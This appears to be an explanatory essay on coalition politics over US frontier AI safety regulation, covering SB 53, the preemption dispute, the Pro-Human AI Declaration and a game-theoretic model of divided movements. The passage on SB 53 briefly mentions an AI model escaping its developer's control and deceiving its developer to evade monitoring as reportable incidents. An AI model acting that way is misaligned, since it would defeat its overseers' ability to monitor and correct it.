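# Coalition Dynamics in Contests over AI Safety Regulation

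## The contest over AI safety rules: actors and basic terms

AI safety regulation is law that aims to prevent the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI) from causing large-scale harm. The European Union adopted one general statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent, and since 2024 companies, campaign groups, state governments and the White House have fought over whether to write such rules, what to put in them and which level of government may enforce them. None of these groups can win alone, so they look for partners, who often want the same vote for different reasons. For example, a parent worried about chatbots, a scientist worried about engineered viruses and a company that already does most of what a bill requires can all support that bill.

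### What a safety rule asks of a company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, shows the basic pattern. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law addresses a narrow danger, "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes biased hiring tools and chatbots that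 harm teenagers one at a time. Groups mainly concerned with those harms have to decide whether such a law is worth their effort.

The law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan. The plan must explain how the company judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, and how it uses outside assessors. The company, not the state, sets the danger thresholds, and the law holds the company to its own plan. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest companies in this class, with about $500 million in annual revenue, one penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

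SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

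Audits go further because an outside examiner checks the company's claims. SB 53 does not require them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists independent audits among the requirements of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year before he signed SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of 4 June 2026, would also require audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

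Liability lets people sue after harm has occurred. Another law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes two bills that would make those who build or run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable in court for hacking. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy co-wrote one of the bills.

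Approval before release reverses the usual order, because the company must wait for the government's permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes close to this, since it would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is milder and would let a developer release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. So when two people say they favour AI safety rules, one may mean that companies should post a document on a website, and the other that the government should be able to stop a release.

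### Why preemption became the main American dispute

Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. It became a central issue because states passed AI laws while Congress did not. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called the result a patchwork. It argued that varying state laws impose costs on American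 companies that their foreign competitors avoid, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

Those totals overstate the problem for safety rules because they include AI bills of every kind. CSET sorted the 18 AI laws that California enacted in 2024 into six topics, including election content, digital likenesses and health care, but none of the six was catastrophic risk. Frontier bills can also be very similar. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold, $500 million threshold and 15-day reporting period as California's law. Industry is still right that definitions can diverge as more states legislate. California's legislators seem to have seen the appeal of uniform rules, at least within the state, since SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks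 that cities and counties adopted from 2025 on.

President Trump cannot cancel these state laws himself. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that his December 2025 executive order does not itself preempt any of them. The order directs federal agencies to act against them through lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on funding. Displacing the laws across the board would take an act of Congress, and its effect would depend heavily on its wording.

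A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more of companies than Congress does, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. A safety group can see the same audit requirement as progress if it is a floor and as a bad trade if it is a ceiling, because the ceiling would block every stronger state law, current or future. The FRONTIER Act began with a clause that barred new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed turning that clause into a floor.

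CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, and Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, debated federal preemption on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Schruers asked for one harmonised national approach. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objected even to a temporary freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

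### Who takes part

Frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, train the largest models and would carry most of the new duties, but they do not act together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei have funded the rival group Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the outcome because the rules would bind it and its competitors.

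Investors such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another backer of Leading the Future, want the industry to have leeway to develop AI. Most start-ups fall below thresholds like California's, but they feature prominently in the debate. Schruers argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most.

Safety organisations work to prevent catastrophes. Two of them, the youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. AI ethics and civil rights groups focus on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*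 (2026).

Unions get involved because of jobs and working conditions. They can gain from a safety law without sharing the main concern behind it. For example, SB 53 gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that is to plan a public computing cluster. Child-safety groups often argue from the example of social media. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations urged Newsom to support SB 53, arguing that similar guardrails could have protected children from the previous generation of apps.

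Populist conservatives distrust the technology companies and claim to speak for ordinary Republican voters. Amy Kremer, a long-time Tea Party figure, chairs one of their groups, Humans First. The pro-technology right, which includes the Trump White House, believes regulation slows growth and hinders the United States in its race with China. Libertarians take a similar position because they are generally suspicious of the state. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, argues for a light-touch law and points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto.

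State legislators wrote the laws in dispute, and many defend their power to write more. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year federal freeze. Two of the best known, Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, have since won seats in Congress.

### Six terms

- A *coalition* is a set of groups that act together for or against a rule, whether or not they share reasons or a formal organisation. The signatories of the letter for SB 53 formed one.
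- A *cleavage* is a lasting social or political division, such as party, class, religion or region, that shapes whom people trust. A campaigner in upstate New York appeals to one when she describes data centres as an industry that enriches itself at the expense of small rural towns.
- A *wedge* is an issue or label that someone raises because it divides the members of a rival coalition. Trump's phrase "Woke AI" is one if its purpose is to detach conservatives from state AI laws.
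- *Salience* is how much weight an issue has in people's attention and votes, as distinct from which side they take. In exit polling in November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, which is a side; 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which is salience.
- A *blocking coalition* can stop a measure and needs agreement only on saying no. Senators needed no common AI policy to vote 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025.
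- An *enacting coalition* can pass a measure and needs agreement on its text. A federal frontier AI law would in practice need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, as well as a House majority and the president's signature.

Two of these terms are harder to apply than they seem. Whether a label is a wedge depends on its purpose, which politicians seldom state publicly. The salience figure combines AI with data centres, so it counts voters angry about electricity bills the same as voters who fear losing control of AI.

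### Cross-cutting cleavages

Cleavages cross-cut when a person's side on one gives little indication of their side on another. If party, region and attitude to technology companies all lined up, the same people would oppose each other in every fight, and courting an opponent would be pointless. Suppose instead that the only divisions are party and how tightly to regulate AI companies, and that both parties are split over regulation, which makes four groups. Fiefia is a Republican who wants tighter rules, while the Republican White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. Wiener is a Democrat who also wants tighter rules, while Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, voices concern about AI but stresses American competitiveness. Each group shares a position with two of the other three. A third division that cut across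 both would make eight groups, and each would disagree about everything with only one of the other seven.

Real groups differ in size and their divisions overlap, so the arithmetic explains only why there are so many potential partners. Before the 2026 elections, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* found several such pairings under way. Casar, who leads the House progressives, was planning to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, although libertarians are natural opponents of the pause in AI development he has proposed. In New York, a centrist governor and a progressive state senator both supported a moratorium on data centres, then disagreed over how long it should last.

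A group's allies also have to be acceptable to its own side. When people with anti-Trump signs came to data-centre protests organised by Humans First, the group had to defend itself to other conservatives. Some conservative outlets disavowed it, and critics accused it of astroturfing, presenting a campaign as spontaneous citizen action while hiding the organisation or money behind it. An ally who agrees with a group on only one question is also easy for the other side to approach.

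The midterms give some reason to doubt that AI will keep cutting across party lines. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry, and a Republican lobbyist quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) concedes that her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate". If hostility to AI companies becomes a mark of being a Democrat, sharing it will do more political harm to Republicans like Fiefia. The early signs from Congress are mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican will chair a new House caucus on AI safety, but that Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes.

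### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

As of the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The main events up to then were these:

- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
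- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year preemption clause.
- 23 July 2026: The same two sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a floor for state laws.

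## How groups with different motives come to back the same rule

Different kinds of groups usually form a coalition when an event gives them all a reason to act at the same time. The event can be a threat, such as the push for federal preemption, when a child-safety group, a privacy group and a state legislator each stood to lose different laws they had worked for. It can also be an opportunity, as when SB 53 awaited Governor Newsom's signature and more than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations had an obvious moment to appeal to him together.

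The groups then need a demand that every member can support without giving up something else it wants. In London in February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes speakers who talked about extinction, corporate power and Apple's App Store prices. Their common request was to slow down, which works for a march but which nobody could enact as written. More groups can sign a demand that has fewer details, but it gives lawmakers less to put into law. Most lobbying alliances avoid this problem by staying small. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes, 2025), which surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 American states, found that coalitions tend to have ten members or fewer.

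Groups that share no donors, members or party rarely approach each other, so a broker has to introduce them. The broker needs to be someone several of the groups know and none of them distrusts. *Power in a Union*, a study of how unexpected partnerships form, points out that such alliances join groups with few earlier ties, and so change which issues seem to belong together in politics.

Once groups form a coalition, they divide the work according to what each has. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) traces this in the years before the 1996 US welfare reform, when advocates for the poor made up for limited resources by working with groups unlike themselves. Their coalitions pooled different kinds of resources and passed on information.

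The members also agree, often without saying so, to keep their other disputes out of the alliance. They remain free to oppose each other on everything else, and they do so at election time. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) summarises research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who found that American interest groups resemble two party camps when they endorse and fund candidates, but not when they lobby on bills. So an alliance may last through a committee hearing and then split over a primary.

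### Beliefs, profits and the cost of organising

The political scientist Paul Sabatier set out the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. It ranks beliefs in three layers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature and basic values, such as whether liberty matters more than equality, and people almost never give them up. Policy core beliefs concern how serious the main problem in one policy field is, what causes it, and whether companies, states or the federal government should deal with it. Secondary beliefs are about details such as a reporting deadline or a revenue threshold. For Sabatier, a coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate over years, so signing a single joint letter does not make its signers a coalition.

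The framework predicts that coalition members will trade away details long before they give up policy core beliefs, and that who sides with whom in a field will stay much the same for a decade or more. On this account, Representative Trahan could fairly easily offer her Republican co-sponsor a longer reporting deadline. It would be much harder to compromise on whether federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for the states, because that settles who governs AI. The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act split over this question in November 2026. The prediction about stability is untested in the American contest over frontier AI, which is only about three years old.

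Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, named his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, the bootleggers gave them money, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle's account predicts that lasting rules will have both kinds of supporter, and that the details will suit the supporters who profit.

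Opponents of AI safety rules have used the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison as an accusation. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, did so in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which describes the bootleggers as executives who want regulation to shield them from competitors. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it funds supporters of stricter rules that would also bind its rivals. SB 53 fits the accusation only partly, because its heaviest duties fall only on large developers and spare the small competitors that a bootlegger would most want to burden. A large company that already publishes safety plans could still gain on large rivals that do not. Who profits from a rule also does not settle whether the rule is good. Bootleggers' profits from a Sunday closing law, for example, would not show whether the law reduced drunkenness.

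Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why so many possible coalitions never form. Suppose a rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people, or $1 billion in all, and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. Nobody would pay $5 million to gain $10. Giving $5 doesn't make sense either, because one small gift won't decide the outcome and everyone gets the benefit whether they gave or not. Suppose the same rule would also cost five companies $100 million each. Any one of them could fund a $5 million campaign against the rule by itself and, if it worked, come out $95 million ahead. In general, a member will act alone if its own share of the group's gain exceeds the cost of acting.

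Olson predicts that a few companies with large stakes will out-organise a public whose members each have a small stake, even when the public's total stake is bigger. He allows for two exceptions. An organisation can offer benefits to members only, as a union does with legal help, and do its political work as a by-product. One rich backer can also pay for everyone. Both exceptions matter for AI because a safety campaign can work through existing unions and churches or find a philanthropist to fund it.

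Each person has a large stake in avoiding extinction, but the free-rider argument still applies because one person's effort barely changes the odds. The argument explains conviction less well. Transformer reported that a picture-book author at the London march had spent six hours making a flag, which is hard to explain as a calculation of her share of the benefit.

### When diversity helps

These accounts explain why different kinds of groups might form a coalition, but not whether doing so helps them win. Early studies by Donald Haider-Markel, and by Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner, found no link, or a negative one, between lobbying in a coalition and getting results. Later researchers compared different kinds of coalitions.

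Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition of a business association and a charity, for example, is useful to a politician because it signals that interests which normally disagree have found a compromise. It also takes more resources to run and may harm its members' reputations. Junk expected the balance to depend on how many other lobbyists were active on the issue, and the results supported this. More diverse coalitions were less successful on issues with few other lobbyists, but significantly more successful on issues with many.

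In Junk's study, salience means attention among lobbyists, which may differ from attention among voters. AI now seems to attract plenty of both. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, cites a watchdog's estimate that a quarter of Washington's 13,000 federal lobbyists work on AI issues. That suggests diverse alliances would do better in the main vote on a federal bill. But many clauses in such a bill attract far less lobbying, and a few like-minded specialists might do better on those, such as the definition of a qualified auditor.

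Most bills in Congress die because no committee takes them up. Geoffrey Lorenz studied this stage in *Prioritized Interests* (2020), using data on the positions that organisations took on more than 4,700 bills. He argues that committee leaders look for signs that a bill can survive later votes, and that support from many different industries and causes is one such sign. He found that committees were more likely to consider bills with diverse supporters. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz adds that the kind of support a bill needs changes when the parties share power, as they will from January 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

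Federal agencies respond to somewhat different signals than Congress does. An agency must invite public comments when it proposes a rule, and organisations often sign one together. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, compared such joint comments with what agencies did on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. A union and a conservative think tank that comment together on an AI rule may thus gain more influence from being different types of organisation than from having different politics. Their political differences should matter more in Congress, where the votes come from parties.

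Dwidar's other article of that year, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, is about groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. A mix of organisations and more money predicted that their advocacy for the most disadvantaged would have influence, but coalition membership alone did not. Her later book covers more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, she concludes that coalitions make success systematically more likely only when their members bring different specialties and their structure helps members learn from each other.

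All of this evidence is observational. Groups choose their allies, and they may find it easier to recruit partners unlike themselves for a proposal that would have done well anyway. Phinney's evidence comes from a single reform, so it is better at showing how such alliances work than how often they win.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The best-documented attempt to build such a coalition around AI is by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (The Verge) that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and pro-Trump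 media figures.

The broker was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, who invited the participants whom Nguyen interviewed. A trial meeting had already taken place in Manhattan, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had spent months in talks with him. She helped draft the text, although she could not attend. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), several workshops produced the declaration and the New Orleans meeting ratified it. Even the least popular item was approved by 94 percent of those present, which is less surprising if most of the bargaining was already over and the host had chosen the guests.

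The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had drawn up its Asilomar principles with industry figures, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that the change was deliberate. She had seen corporate interests dominate earlier events because of their size and funding. In Yandle's terms, the institute invited the Baptists and kept out the most likely bootleggers, though the teachers and actors it invited also had a financial interest in protecting their jobs.

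*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others call for off-switches, safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives. The signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union can therefore sign without committing to lobby for a ban on superintelligence.

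The unions mainly gained influence over lawmakers. Weingarten said her federation might have pushed child safety on its own, but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. With other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the right, she said, it could make them nervous. The text also says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, and that people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates.

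Populist conservatives got language about family, faith communities and religious liberty, and a rule against legal personhood for AI. They also got support in an argument within their own party. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that signed, had already told Weigel that the president's main adviser on AI represented Big Tech and was out of step with Trump's voters (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025). The broker did not have to persuade Toscano to work with unions. *Excerpts on AI* records him urging a conference of national conservatives to do so because unions have long experience of confronting technological change.

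The principles do not mention discrimination by AI systems, copyright, collective bargaining, data centres, federal preemption or competition with China. Several of these topics would probably have divided the attendees. Unions want bargaining rights that many conservatives oppose, and civil rights groups object to biased systems in terms that much of the right rejects. The most serious omission is preemption, since it was the main American dispute at the time and signatories could leave New Orleans with opposite views on it. Joe Allen, an attendee from Humans First, recalled that attendees quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text rules out only designs that can control weapons of mass destruction.

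The partners divided the work of winning public support. In February 2026, before publishing the declaration on 4 March, the institute began an advertising campaign in five states, budgeted at up to $8 million. As a charity, it could not endorse candidates. That same month it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). Nguyen reports at least 69 percent support for every principle, though the sponsor had an interest in the result and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition from a progressive campaign group, presents the same text as a stand against billionaires like Musk and Altman. In the press release, Toscano presented it as a defence of the family. Each group could address its own supporters in its own terms, which a single spokesperson could not have done.

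By July 2026, more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, according to its website. Industry was excluded from the drafting but not from signing, and the signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, has since co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a formal body of more than 50 organisations that plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy work. Coordinating that work is harder than collecting signatures, and closer to what Sabatier meant by a coalition. The signatories agree that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, but they have not yet shown that they agree on who should regulate them.

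Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China.

### Broad tent or narrow tent

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to seek more such alliances. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out the case for a broad coalition, starting with protest turnout. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for Humans First, argues that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw far more. He thinks safety arguments will never outweigh the industry's money unless safety advocates join constituencies that have power of their own. Turnout at the London march gives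 his view some support. It peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, though 300 is still a small crowd for London.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He expects that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would drop the one that set safety advocates apart, the risk of extinction. Causes that draw large protests, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy. He thinks the safety community's real assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could damage both.

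McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that organised groups will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, the legislation will leave out their concerns anyway. Transformer adds that extinction already came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll. The issue therefore has little to lose from being raised alongside others.

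Advocates of a narrow coalition can answer that people who rank extinction last among their concerns will not fight to keep the provisions against it when a bill has to be cut. The problem is worse for advocates who believe that only a drastic measure, such as an international pause, will help. Allies who joined because of electricity prices would have no reason to accept the sacrifices a pause would require.

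SB 53 suggests that a broad alliance need not weaken a bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything that youth-safety groups work on, yet some of them supported the bill. But two safety organisations had sponsored it, and other groups backed an existing text. A coalition that writes its bill together may not keep it as narrow.

Both camps also want to avoid a party label, but they disagree about how. The narrow view is that every added cause drives away people who disagree with it, and that even climate change became a partisan issue in the United States despite appeals to save the planet for everyone's children. The broad view is that the present safety community has an image problem. Many of its leading figures have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by quantitative reasoning, and a former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington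 regards effective altruists as "the devil". A list that includes both Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America would be hard to associate with one party.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave another reason to open up in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that outsiders resist when they see a small group collecting money and influence, because they cannot tell good intentions from a grab for power. Work that informs the public looks more legitimate. But broad outreach can also harm a group's reputation. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI labs the proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the words.

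A later reviewer of Ngo's post argues that under the American electoral system, any issue that becomes important to voters will split them by party, however carefully its advocates speak. If so, a broad coalition that succeeded in drawing attention to an issue would also make it partisan, and a narrow coalition would avoid this only while few people cared about the issue. Judging by exit polls from November 2026, more than a few people probably care now.

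## Why divided movements tend to lose: a model and its limits

More than two years before Max Tegmark convened the New Orleans meeting, he and Peter Park, both at MIT, asked in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) why people whose livelihoods AI threatens were not resisting it together. Artists, actors and writers were already losing work to AI systems, while most other professions waited to see whether the same would happen to them. Park and Tegmark answered with a game-theoretic model, in which each participant does whatever it expects will benefit it most. Their main result is that a movement facing a much stronger opponent has its best chance when it is completely united. The model also implies that some division can help against a weak opponent, and that members may refuse to unite even when unity would help them win.

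### A war of many battles

Park and Tegmark imagine two movements. One, which they call pro-human, wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people rather than replace them, and the other wants no such limits. The pro-human movement has m parts and its opponent has n. They fight one battle at a time, and each result moves the front line one step into the loser's territory. The pro-human movement wins the war when it gets n battles ahead and loses when it falls m behind. A movement with more parts can therefore survive more lost battles, but each of its parts is weaker.

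The pro-human movement has a total strength F, a single number that stands for money, people, public support and morale. Each of its parts has strength F/m. The opponent has s times as much in total, so each of its parts has sF/n. A side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of the part it sends, which makes the odds x to 1 in the opponent's favour, where x = sm/n. A standard result about repeated bets, known as the gambler's ruin, then gives the pro-human movement's chance of winning the war:

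q = (1 − xᵐ)/(1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), or m/(m + n) when x = 1.

Suppose the opponent is twice as strong (s = 2) and has two parts. A united pro-human movement sends strength F against strength F, so it has an even chance in each battle. It wins the war if it gets two battles ahead and loses if it falls one behind. Half the time it loses the first battle, a quarter of the time it wins the first two, and in the remaining quarter it wins one, loses one and is back where it started. It therefore wins the war one time in three. If it splits in half, each half has strength F/2 and wins only a third of its battles. The movement can now survive one defeat, but its chance of winning the war drops to one in five.

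| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong | Chance of winning if the opponent is half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

The last column shows why division can help. Against an opponent half its strength, a united movement wins four battles in five, but one unlucky loss at the start eliminates it. A movement split into two halves wins only two battles in three, but it can survive one loss.

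Park and Tegmark prove that once s is large enough, unity is best and every further split lowers the chance of winning. How large s must be depends on how much luck affects battles. In a more general version of the model, they add a randomness parameter, R, and replace x with x to the power 1/R. The figures above use R = 1. A higher R means weak parts beat strong ones more often. With an opponent twice as strong, one part and two parts do equally well at R = 2. At R = 5, the two-part movement has a 0.43 chance of winning, compared with 0.33 for the united one. So even an outmatched movement should divide if battles are mostly luck, but Park and Tegmark do not estimate how much luck there is in political fights.

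### Why members refuse to unite

Unity needs everyone's consent in the model, because any member can veto it. Each member also pays a cost c at once, for example by spending time and money on another group's campaign. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit b in every later period. Members care less about later periods, at a discount rate r, so the whole stream of benefits is worth b/(eʳ − 1) to them now. A member agrees to unite if

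(rise in q) × b/(eʳ − 1) > c.

Moving from two parts to one raises q by 0.13 against the opponent that is twice as strong. Suppose the benefit b is 1 and the cost c is 0.5. The expected gain is 2.60, far more than the cost, for a patient member with r = 0.05, who values a benefit about 5 percent less for each period of delay. For an impatient member with r = 0.5, the gain is only 0.21, which is less than the cost of joining. Joining is worthwhile only for members whose discount rate is below about 0.24.

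Park and Tegmark name five causes of disunity, each corresponding to a change in one of these numbers. Each row of the table changes one number for the patient member, whose cost of joining stays at 0.5.

| Cause | What it means | Example | Expected gain from uniting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Caring little about the future | r = 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Naivety | Underestimating what defeat would cost | b = 0.1 | 0.26 |
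| Collaborationism | Expecting to benefit if the opponent wins | b = −1 | −2.60 |
| Defeatism | Believing the opponent is unbeatable | s = 20 | 0.13 |
| Complacency | Believing the opponent is weak | s = 0.5 | −0.74 |

Defeatism and complacency are opposite mistakes, but both make unity look pointless. Campaigners who try to correct one may encourage the other. For example, a speech about how rich and powerful the AI companies are might shake complacent listeners but convince others that resistance is hopeless.

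Based on the model, Park and Tegmark also advise showing people whose jobs are safe for now that AI will eventually threaten those jobs too. In 2023 artists were struggling to find lawyers for copyright claims against AI companies. Park and Tegmark suggest that lawyers would be more willing to help if they realised that AI might replace them too.

### How far to trust the model

This model rules out the free riding that Mancur Olson described. One refusal cancels the whole agreement, so nobody can stay out and still benefit from others' unity. People can do that in real campaigns, so the joining condition is too optimistic for most coalitions. Even in the model, patient members may fail to unite, because a member who expects someone else to veto the agreement has no reason to vote for it.

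In the model, all parts of a movement are identical, and their strengths add up when they merge. This leaves out the possibility that a merger drives supporters away, which worries people who favour a narrow coalition. By the formula, merging two parts into one against the opponent that is twice as strong still helps unless the movement loses more than about 36 percent of its strength in the process. Because its parts are identical, the model also cannot represent Junk's finding that diversity helps some coalitions and hurts others.

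The model also fixes the order of battles. In Park and Tegmark's diagram, the technology companies fight the current victims of AI, then the most vulnerable of the future victims, and so on. The opponent in the model makes no choices, whereas real companies can choose whom to confront, buy off one member with a side payment, or use a wedge to set two members against each other. Despite the paper's title, nobody in the model divides the members, who stay apart because of their own beliefs and preferences.

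The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Park and Tegmark describe three military campaigns in which armies beat a scattered enemy piece by piece. In 1796 and 1797, for example, Napoleon's 38,000 men defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by fighting them separately. With those numbers, the basic formula gives Napoleon a 42 percent chance against a single enemy army and 46 percent against two equal halves. Division therefore explains little of his success, unless troop numbers mattered more in his battles than the formula assumes.

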